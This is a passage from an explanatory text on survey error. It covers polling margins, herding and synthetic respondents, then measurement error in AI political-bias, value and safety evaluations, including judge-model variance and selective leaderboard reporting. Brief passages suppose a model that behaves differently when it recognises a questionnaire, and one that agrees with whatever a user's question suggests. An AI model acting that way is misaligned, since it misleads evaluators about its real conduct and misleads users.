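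No single method guaranteed accuracy. Polls that recruited volunteers online did about as well as those that sampled from lists of registered voters, and neither telephone nor internet polls were consistently more accurate. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, a review of pollster ratings on Nate Silver's website, was more cautious than AAPOR's task force and called the results "decidedly mixed".

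### How far real errors exceed stated margins

Pollsters could also improve by being more honest about their errors, even if the errors stayed the same size. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) provides the best test of stated margins of error. It compares 4,221 polls, all completed in the final three weeks of a campaign, with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

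For each poll, the researchers subtracted the Republican's actual share of the two-party vote from the share in the poll. They squared these errors, averaged them and took the square root, which counts large misses more heavily. The result was a typical error of about 3.5 points. Pollsters usually state a margin of error of about 3.5 points for 800 respondents, but that margin implies a typical error of only 1.8 points (3.5 divided by 1.96). Real errors were therefore about twice as large as the stated margins implied.

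| Office | Typical error | Error expected from chance | 95% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% |
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% |

Voters changing their minds explained little of this. In a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns, the typical error was about the same one month before the election as one week before.

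Shirani-Mehr and colleagues then separated the error that all polls of an election shared from the differences between individual polls. In their statistical model, each poll's result varies around the true vote share plus a bias common to that election. The variance around this point is:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + τ²

The first part is the usual sampling variance, with p as the expected share. The second part, τ² (tau squared), is extra variation that arises, for example, when pollsters weight their samples differently. The average size of the shared bias was 2.1 points in Senate elections, 2.3 in elections for governor and 1.2 in presidential elections.

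Averaging many polls removes most of the variation but none of the shared bias. Suppose that all polls of an election are biased by 2 points in the same direction, and that each also varies by a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The typical errors are then:

one poll: √(2² + 2.5²) = 3.2 points

average of 25 polls: √(2² + 2.5²/25) = 2.1 points

Averaging 1,000 polls would still leave an error of 2 points. An average can therefore look very precise even when every poll is wrong in the same way. Pollsters often share a bias because the same kinds of people are hard for all of them to reach and because they use similar rules to guess who will vote.

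The shared bias showed no clear trend between 1998 and 2014, even though typical response rates fell from 36% to 9% over roughly the same period. Better weighting may have made up for some of the lost respondents.

Part of the gap between stated and real error arises because many pollsters ignore the effect of weighting when they calculate the margin of error. Including it would make the margin about 30% larger for some leading polls. AAPOR's 2026 code requires researchers to say whether they made this correction. They must also acknowledge that every survey contains error they cannot measure, but they don't have to estimate it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues wanted pollsters to go further and use the errors of past polls to calculate a more realistic margin. A pollster can follow the code fully and still publish a margin about half the size it should be.

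### Herding

Herding means that pollsters adjust their results, or choose which results to publish, in ways that bring them closer to other polls. A pollster might try several reasonable ways of weighting a sample and pick the one that gives the result closest to other polls. They might also conduct more interviews when the first results look odd, or not publish an unusual poll. Herding can happen without pollsters coordinating. A pollster has good reason to check a surprising result for mistakes, but if they check only surprising results, the published polls will agree too closely.

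Random sampling should produce some disagreement even when every poll is done perfectly. If two parties each have 34% of the vote, the standard error of the lead in a random sample is:

√((0.34 + 0.34)/n)

Under random sampling, the lead between Labour and the Conservatives in a poll of 1,000 respondents would have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Given the sample sizes that the nine British firms used for their final polls in 2015, their leads should have had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The actual figure was about 1.1, and every lead was between two points for Labour and one point for the Conservatives.

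Such close agreement is suspicious, but weighting by past vote can make polls vary less than simple random samples would. Sturgis and colleagues therefore tracked the variation during the campaign. After allowing for larger samples, it fell by about half between the early campaign and the day before the election, but there were too few polls to rule out chance. The panel also reweighted all nine final polls in the same way, and the results spread out, ranging from a four-point Labour lead to a two-point Conservative lead. The panel concluded that herding might have contributed to the agreement, but probably not through deliberate collusion.

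Herding makes readers too confident, because they treat nine similar polls as nine independent pieces of evidence. It does not by itself make polls wrong, since pollsters could herd towards the right answer.

Disclosure rules may not expose herding because they apply only to published polls. A pollster might find that one weighting method gives the Conservatives a five-point lead and another gives a tie, then publish the tie and describe the second method accurately. Readers would have the full method for the published result but wouldn't know about the five-point lead. If the pollster doesn't publish a poll at all, the rules don't require them to disclose anything about it.

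The panel recommended that members of the British Polling Council register each poll before starting interviews and list the planned sample size, dates and weighting targets. Outsiders could then see if a pollster had not published a poll or had changed its method. The panel also wanted pollsters to announce any change in weighting since their previous poll. A determined pollster could still herd, but would leave more evidence of it.

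Suspicions of herding returned in 2024. Polls in the most competitive American states had a standard deviation of 2.3 points around each state's average, down from 3.3 in 2020. Pasek and colleagues compared each poll with the average of other polls from the seven days before its release and the average from the seven days after. If a pollster had copied earlier polls, its results should be closer to the earlier average. Only one firm clearly showed this pattern, and the task force concluded that polls agreed because more pollsters were weighting their samples in similar ways, including by past vote.

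This test works best when opinion is changing. If the average hardly changes for weeks, a pollster who copies it will be equally close to the polls published before and after its own. The 2024 polls moved only slightly during the campaign, so the test could have missed some herding. The task force found stronger evidence against herding when it applied the same weights to the raw samples, which then varied about as little as the published results. But polls that rely on the same weights can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is still weak evidence that they are right.

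### Are transparent pollsters more accurate?

The polling website 538 rated pollsters on both accuracy and transparency (Morris, 2024, *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*). Such ratings help readers decide which polls to trust, but they cannot show that transparency improves accuracy, because transparency raises a pollster's rating even when its polls are no more accurate than others'.

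To test whether openness and accuracy go together, researchers would need to compare the errors of open and secretive pollsters in the same elections. Pasek and colleagues compared firms by their politics, experience and number of polls, but not by their openness. Sturgis and colleagues could not make the comparison because all nine firms in their data belonged to the British Polling Council. One 2015 poll from outside the Council, by SurveyMonkey, got the Conservative lead almost exactly right, but only because it underestimated both parties by similar amounts, the Conservatives by 4 points and Labour by 3.

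Even if researchers found that open pollsters were more accurate, openness might not be the reason. Pasek and colleagues found that polls from Republican firms had smaller errors in 2024, but a similar analysis of 2022 did not find this. The difference is probably because Republican firms tend to publish results that favour Republicans, which reduces their errors in years when other polls lean towards Democrats. Firms that published many polls also did better, perhaps because they had more money and experience. Large, experienced firms may also find disclosure easier, so they could be both more open and more accurate without openness causing the accuracy.

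As with ISO certificates, a better test would follow the same pollsters before and after they joined the scheme. Suppose the average error of the firms that joined fell from 5 points to 3, while the average error of the firms that stayed out fell from 6 to 4. The members would be 1 point more accurate than the others after joining, but the gap was the same before, which would suggest that the scheme had no effect on accuracy.

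Disclosure is more clearly useful for finding out what went wrong. Investigators cannot compare polls that weighted on education with polls that did not unless they know which ones did. Pasek and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of firms from those of their methods, partly because some firms had not disclosed enough. The whole industry benefits from what investigators learn, including pollsters who disclose nothing, so comparing open firms with secretive ones would miss this benefit.

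News organisations could put more pressure on secretive pollsters by refusing to report their work. *Protecting the integrity of survey research* (Jamieson, Lupia and colleagues, 2023) recommended that publishers publicly commit to using survey data only from sources that explain their weighting and modelling assumptions. A news editor, like a journal editor, can ask for missing facts before agreeing to publish. After the 2015 election, at least one British national newspaper instead announced that it would give polls less prominence, which reduced the rewards for every pollster, including the careful ones.

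A disclosure rule would exclude pollsters who hide their methods, but it would probably have let through all nine final British polls in 2015. Editors who wanted to screen for accuracy would also need to look at pollsters' past errors, and even these are a weak guide when the whole industry shares a new bias.

### Artificial respondents

Survey researchers once expected more than 60% of the people they selected to respond, but Jamieson and colleagues report that the figure now rarely reaches 10%. Finding enough willing people has become slow and expensive. Language models are a cheap alternative because a researcher can describe a person to a model and ask it to answer as that person would. Researchers call these answers synthetic responses or silicon samples.

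In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this on a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who answered the 2025 survey by giving the model GPT-4.1 that person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey. The researchers registered its predictions before any interviews began, so the real results could not have been in its training data.

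The 2026 survey was answered by 1,161 residents. The model predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low average answers. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. This could help researchers choose questions. But some individual predictions were far off. For example, the model predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, but only 37.5% had.

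The simulated people also agreed with each other too much. The variance of their answers averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for real people. The model poorly predicted which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, with a rank correlation of 0.08. The two groups differed little on these mostly local questions, so even two random halves of the human sample gave a correlation of 0.35.

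Simulating more people would not correct such errors, just as 2.4 million ballots did not save the *Literary Digest*.

In May 2026, AAPOR's task force on AI concluded that synthetic responses are particularly risky unless researchers use them only for clearly labelled pilot work, testing questions or exploration (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*). The task force saw less risk in using AI to draft questions, because people normally review the drafts before the survey starts. It placed AI interviewers between the two. They may keep respondents interested, but it is harder to make sure that everyone hears the same question in the same way.

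The task force advises researchers to test AI on the exact task they want it to do, since good results on one task may not carry over to another. It also advises them to repeat the tests, because a company may update its model without warning, and not to rely only on language models to check other language models' work. At a minimum, it wants researchers to disclose what they used AI for, how many respondents were human and how people checked the results.

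AAPOR's members amended the association's code in June 2026 to include similar rules. The code also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for research whose data come mainly from human respondents. Researchers should not use these words for AI-generated data, and simulated people do not count as "participants."

The code allows researchers to combine synthetic responses with human answers, but they must make clear that not all the respondents were human, explain how the synthetic responses were generated and give the number of human responses. Readers need this number to judge precision. If a study has 600 human respondents and 400 simulated ones, a margin of error based on all 1,000 would be 3.1 points, but one based on the 600 people would be 4 points. The code sets no minimum human share for a study to count as a poll.

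A pollster may also collect AI answers without knowing it, when automated programs or people using chatbots fill in online questionnaires for the reward. The code requires researchers to describe any screening for bots and fake profiles, and to state if they took no steps to check the quality of their data, but it does not require them to check. If a supplier cannot say how it used AI, the researcher may report that the information is unknown.

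## 2023 to 2026: survey error in AI value and safety scores

The Baltimore researchers used a model to predict how people would answer a survey. Other researchers put survey questions to models to find out which opinions the models express. Since 2023 they have repeatedly found that the answers depend on details that should not matter, such as the order of the options or the tone of the instructions. Scores on safety tests can also depend heavily on which model does the grading, and the usual margin of error does not account for any of these effects.

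### Poll questions put to models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's surveys. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so the researchers could see how strongly a model favoured A, B or C without asking it many times. They compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Models that companies had trained on human feedback tended to resemble liberal, educated and wealthy people, although some of these models gave conservative answers on religion.

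Comparing a model's survey answers with those of groups of people assumes that the model responds to the content of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that many models instead favoured particular positions and labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the answers were spread almost evenly, as if the models had picked at random. Such a model will seem to agree most with whichever group's answers are most evenly divided.

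Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined a popular online quiz that asks people whether they agree with 62 political statements. Models often declined to choose unless the prompt forced them to, and their answers depended on how the prompt forced them. The answers also changed when the models could reply in their own words, as they normally do with users.

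### Changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international surveys. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the full text of an option. Neither change affects what a question means. Yet changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the average answers of 15 countries. A model could therefore appear to resemble one country with the options in one order and another country with the order reversed.

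Khan and colleagues also looked for values in the models' decisions by asking them to compare job applications. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters into pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences often depended on whether they had to explain their ratings, and on whether the prompt cast them as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Requiring an explanation had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (effect size 0.77) but almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Some of a model's preferences may therefore be stable, but researchers cannot tell which ones without trying several formats.

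When Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from real countries' answers as those countries' answers were from each other. An automatically improved prompt reduced the ratio to 1.9, but a randomly chosen foreign country was still a better guide to a country's opinions than a model was. A model's agreement with a culture on one or two kinds of values barely predicted its agreement on the rest. The same was true of real countries, so short questionnaires have this limit whether models or people answer them.

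The answer options offered to a model can create a finding. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They made the model choose between two outcomes and did not let it call them equal. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries using a four-point scale without a midpoint, and again found unequal values. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time.

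This does not prove that GPT-4o treats all lives equally, since it may have learned the safe answer to an obvious question. But a forced choice can make a trivial tendency, such as how a model breaks ties, look like a ranking of human lives.

### Noise larger than the signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how much of a model's answer was noise. They put ten questions to 12 models, most of them small. Researchers use these questions to place countries on a map of cultural values, where one axis runs from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. They also repeated one version ten times. For each model and question, they calculated:

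noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeats + variation across wordings) / variation between models

All three are standard deviations. A ratio above 1 means the noise in a single answer exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated, or 42%. Changing the tone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

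The ratio somewhat overstates the noise because it adds the standard deviations, although independent sources of variation partly cancel out. If repeats and wordings each had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the models differed by 1, the ratio would be 1.2. Combining them as √(0.6² + 0.6²) gives 0.85, which would pass. The ratio also describes one answer to one wording, and an average over 30 wordings would be much steadier. But Nguyen and Ahmad could not fully measure random variation in the three commercial models, so those models may be noisier than they reported.

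Despite all this, every model that could be placed on the map landed in the half that emphasises self-expression, including models from China. Their precise positions were much less reliable, and a larger model was not necessarily steadier. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, never answered the one on national pride. These questions are important for distinguishing cultures, so the missing answers are not a random subset. If an analyst mistakenly counted refusals as answers that never vary, the models that refused most would also look the most reliable.

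Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make it noisier. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the question became the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the original wording lowered the ratio to 0.95.

Surveys may be useless for base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that these models' answers varied too much with the wording to reveal any political bias.

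### What a model's opinion could mean

Wording affects people's answers too, but that doesn't mean they have no opinions. Someone with a settled view on abortion will usually give the same answer whatever order a pollster lists the options in. If a model's answer reverses when the options are reversed, the researcher has learned how option order affects the model, but very little about what it would tell a user who asked about abortion.

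Researchers could define a model's opinion as its average answer over a stated set of prompts, much as a poll describes a stated population. They would need to explain their choice of prompts, ideally choosing ones that resemble what people really ask, and report the spread of answers. Suppose one model supports a policy in half its answers, whatever the wording. Another supports it in 90% of answers when the question mentions the benefits and 10% when it mentions the costs. Both average 50%, but the second model tends to agree with whatever the user's question suggests, and that tendency may matter more than any opinion.

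Nguyen and Ahmad stress that their ratio tests only reliability, meaning whether repeating a measurement gives the same result. A model trained to give the same answer to every version of a question could still behave differently in an ordinary conversation, especially if it can tell a questionnaire from a real request.

Alternatively, evaluators can examine how models treat people with different opinions rather than ask models for their own. A model can be biased in this sense without holding or stating an opinion. For example, it could write a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other.

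### The companies' tests of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
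- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions produced the most bias. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero.

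OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones; if only 0.1% were political, it would be 10%. Readers need to know what the denominator includes, as they do with a poll's response rate.

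Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair taking opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic considered the top four about equal.

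Because Anthropic was using its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its models, it checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise had agreed only 85% of the time. High agreement means the two models apply the instructions in a similar way, but they could still make the same mistakes.

The two graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked, or one side got a clearly more persuasive argument. Llama 4's low score therefore partly reflects how strict the grader was.

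The test conditions also differed, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model before every conversation) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt included instructions on treating political views fairly. Anthropic acknowledged that such differences could affect the results, published its questions and grading instructions, and called for a shared industry standard. By April 2026 it was reporting scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three outside organisations were helping it with a broader review, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

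### The same models on a different test

Anthropic had published its test, so other researchers could run it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's questions, 5 points below Anthropic's own figure. The model's scores were much lower on the researchers' own test.

The test pairs 50 subjects that Americans associate with the left with 50 that they associate with the right, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. It asks a model to describe how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each subject is, wording each question five ways, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. A judge model checks each pair of answers for slanted framing, such as warnings on only one side. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39% on this measure, called "sentiment consistency", and 64% on a second, "helpfulness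 consistency".

The second name is misleading because the judge rates the helpfulness of each answer on its own, and the researchers average the ratings. A model that refused every request from both sides would treat them identically and still score zero. Claude's 64% therefore means it often held back, but does not by itself indicate that it favoured one side.

Phrasing had a large effect here too. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% for helpfulness when the request began "Argue that" and 39% when it began "Tell me how". With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude's sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%.

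Phan and colleagues repeated the grading with four different judges. This table gives the average of the two measures, in percent, for six models from AI companies:

| Model tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 46.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0 | 51.9 | 59.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
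| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4 | 48.5 | 51.8 | 42.1 |

A model the researchers had trained themselves came first under every judge, but the order of the six models in the table changed. The researchers nevertheless wrote that the ranking stayed the same. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each ranked themselves first among the six, while Claude ranked its own model last. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the top four scored within about a point of each other, so changing the judge was enough to reorder them.

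The test also assumes that a fair model would treat both subjects in a pair alike. This is reasonable for two requests to write a campaign speech. It is harder to defend for pairs such as empathy and logic, or drug decriminalisation and the war on drugs, because the evidence for one may be stronger. If it is, a model would be wrong to describe both in equally warm terms, even though doing so would be consistent.

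Phan and colleagues also placed models on a scale alongside American politicians by asking which of two policies each model preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, between Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The politicians' scores came from answers simulated by another language model. When Claude refused to choose between two policies, the researchers counted half a vote for each, which makes its preferences look weaker.

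Researchers have also used human judges to measure political slant. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

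The large sample makes the estimate of these perceptions precise, but a reader can see a slant in an accurate answer or miss one in skilful persuasion. A model could pass Anthropic's test and still seem slanted to most Americans without either result being wrong. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

### Correcting a judge's mistakes

A judge model's errors can push a score in one direction as well as making it noisier. Suppose that 6% of a model's answers are unsafe. A judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The share it flags is:

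0.90 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 10.1%

The model looks far more dangerous than it is, and nearly half of the flagged answers are safe.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 correction that also applies to medical screening. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe answers it catches) and specificity (the share of safe answers it passes):

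true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.101 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 6%.

Evaluators can estimate the two rates by having people label a sample of answers, which is the expensive part. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a less accurate judge, getting a 95% interval narrower than 10 points took about 200 human labels, even with an unlimited number of machine-graded answers. The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. This works well for arithmetic but less well for political bias, where Anthropic found that people agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

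### Total evaluation error

Messing's total evaluation error covers the choice of judge along with the choice of items and prompts, and adds up the variance from each. In simplified form:

variance of the score = item variance / items + prompt variance / prompts + judge variance / judges + other terms

The other terms cover random variation between repeated runs and variation from combinations of sources, such as when one judge is stricter than the others only about medical questions. Each part of the variance shrinks only when the evaluator adds more of its source, so adding items doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of judge.

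Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 items. The variance between items is 0.05, and the variance between judges' average scores is 0.0009, which means that judges typically differ from the average judge by 3 points. Leaving out the other terms, the standard error is:

judges ignored: √(0.05/1,000) = 0.007

one judge: √(0.05/1,000 + 0.0009) = 0.031

three judges: √(0.05/1,000 + 0.0009/3) = 0.019

An evaluator who ignored the choice of judge would report a margin of error of 1.4 points, when it should be 6 points with one judge and 3.7 with three. If the evaluator kept one judge and wrote 9,000 more items, the standard error would fall only from 0.031 to 0.030. Adding items does not reduce the error from the choice of judge, just as adding polls does not reduce a bias that all polls of an election share.

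### From a pilot study to a better design

Evaluators do not know these variances in advance, so Messing recommends a small pilot study in which several judges grade the same answers under several wordings of the instructions, with repeated runs. A statistical model then estimates how much variation comes from each source. The evaluator can put these estimates into the formula to predict how precise any other design would be before running it. Psychologists developed this approach to decide, for example, how many raters and questions a test needs.

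Messing tried it on AILuminate, the safety test from MLCommons. The data were 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, graded by three judge models. About 94% of the answers were clearly safe, and the judges mostly disagreed over the rest. The variance in the overall score divided up like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
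| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. Wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%, so an evaluator who tried many prompts with a single judge would have missed most of the error.

The formula predicted that using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the simplest design but reduce the error by only another 5%, so most evaluators would have no reason to pay for it.

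Across Messing's safety and political ideology applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. Errors in election polls are also about twice as large as pollsters' margins imply, but the evidence for this is stronger because researchers could compare the polls with election results. Messing's safety analysis had no correct answers to compare with, so its corrected standard errors still leave out any mistake that all the judges share.

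Three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges in general differ. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the share of variance involving judges ranged from 68% to 83%. An evaluator who wants to know how other reasonable judges would score a model needs the wide margin, but it is too wide for one who will always use the same three judges.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has an answer key and needs no judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth version of the prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers to it were cut off for length. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%, so a single missing instruction could change the conclusion about where the error comes from. In tests of agents, the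 harness, which the framework treats as part of the prompt, is another source of variation.

Averaging over judges and prompts can also make grades more accurate. On 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, agreement with the human voter rose from 67.0% with one judge and one prompt to 72.5% with three judges and five prompts. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid for Messing's work, but the findings are not favorable to AILuminate.

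### How NIST divides the error

NIST's 2026 report on statistical models distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. According to Messing, its method also separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. Evaluators need to know which is larger, as an invented example shows.

Two models each score 50% on a test with 100 questions. The first always gets the same 50 questions right, while the second has an even chance on every question. If each model takes the test once, the standard error of its score as an estimate of its performance on similar questions in general is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, for both.

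Now suppose each model takes the test ten times. The second has given 1,000 independent answers, so its standard error falls to √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. The first has given the same 100 answers ten times, so its standard error is still 5 points. An evaluator who calculated the first model's margin only from repeated runs would report zero, because it scores 50% every time. Zero is correct for these exact questions but much too small as a margin for other questions.

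NIST's approach suits tests with an answer key, where questions and repeated runs are the main sources of variation. Messing's also accounts for variation from the wording, the judge and the combinations of these, so it is more useful for value and safety tests. It requires more data, since the evaluator has to vary all of these sources in a pilot study.

### Publishing the best of many trials

Both methods assume that evaluators report the results they get. Chatbot Arena turns its votes into ratings like those in chess, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that the site privately tested 27 versions of Meta's Llama 4 before its launch, and that only the best score became public.

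Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good, and that chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer who tests one version will get the right rating on average. A developer who tests 27 and publishes the highest will exaggerate by about 20 points, because the luckiest of 27 random draws is typically two standard deviations above the mean. In general:

expected exaggeration = expected maximum of K standard normal draws × standard deviation of the noise

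The expected maximum is 0 for one trial, about 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If the versions really differ, choosing the best also gives users a better model. But the chosen version's rating will still tend to be too high, because it probably won partly by luck.

Messing estimated how many rating points a developer could gain by publishing the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions. The last column uses the typical number of votes a model has at launch.

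| Who compares the answers | About 160 votes per model | 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

More votes remove most of the developer's advantage when the voters are human, but the developer keeps most of it when a single model is the judge, because more comparisons do not remove that judge's quirks. A 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of contests, but it can still matter when the top models' scores are close. Messing cites research in which dropping 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first.

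Singh and colleagues also complained that developers could withdraw poor scores, and that companies keeping their models private had received 61.4% of the site's data. Training on such data improved performance on Arena-style questions by up to 112%, without similar gains on other tests. A developer with more of this data could therefore climb the leaderboard without building a generally better model.

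LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it did not treat a developer unfairly just because a competitor chose to submit more versions. It also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. Equal access would answer the charge of favouritism, but the best of 27 scores would still be too high on average, even if every developer could test 27 versions. LMArena could keep unreleased models' scores private and still state how many versions a developer had tested.

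Votes can also reflect what people have heard about a model. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models after reading a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it (*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*). The description still affected their ratings after they had used the model. Chatbot Arena avoids the most direct form of this problem by hiding the models' names until people have voted.

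Selective reporting, like herding in polls, is hard to detect because readers see only the results that someone chose to publish. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who test models' values register their plans in advance, as the British inquiry recommended for polls in 2016. A leaderboard could require developers to register every version before testing. It could also discard the votes from private trials and rate the released model only on new votes, so that luck in the trials would not affect its rating. Neither rule would work for tests with public questions, because developers can run those on their own computers as often as they like, and nobody else sees the scores they discard.

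## 2025 to 2026: what an AI evaluation report should disclose

Readers can account for discarded scores, or anything else about a test, only if the evaluator describes how the test was run. Between August 2025 and July 2026, a team of researchers, NIST, OpenAI and an international network of government institutes each published a proposal on what that description should include. The proposals, all voluntary, cover much of what AAPOR requires of pollsters and add details that pollsters have not needed, such as which tools a model could use and how long it could work.

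### The four proposals

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a report that includes the results of their safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argued that these reports frequently omit basic details. For its report on o3, for example, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a published test about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers could not compare the score with earlier results unless they knew exactly what OpenAI had changed.

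STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Its eight authors, two of them from the non-profit evaluator METR, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has about 20 questions, and many would be familiar to a pollster, such as how many items the test has and how often the graders agreed. Others ask developers what results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release.

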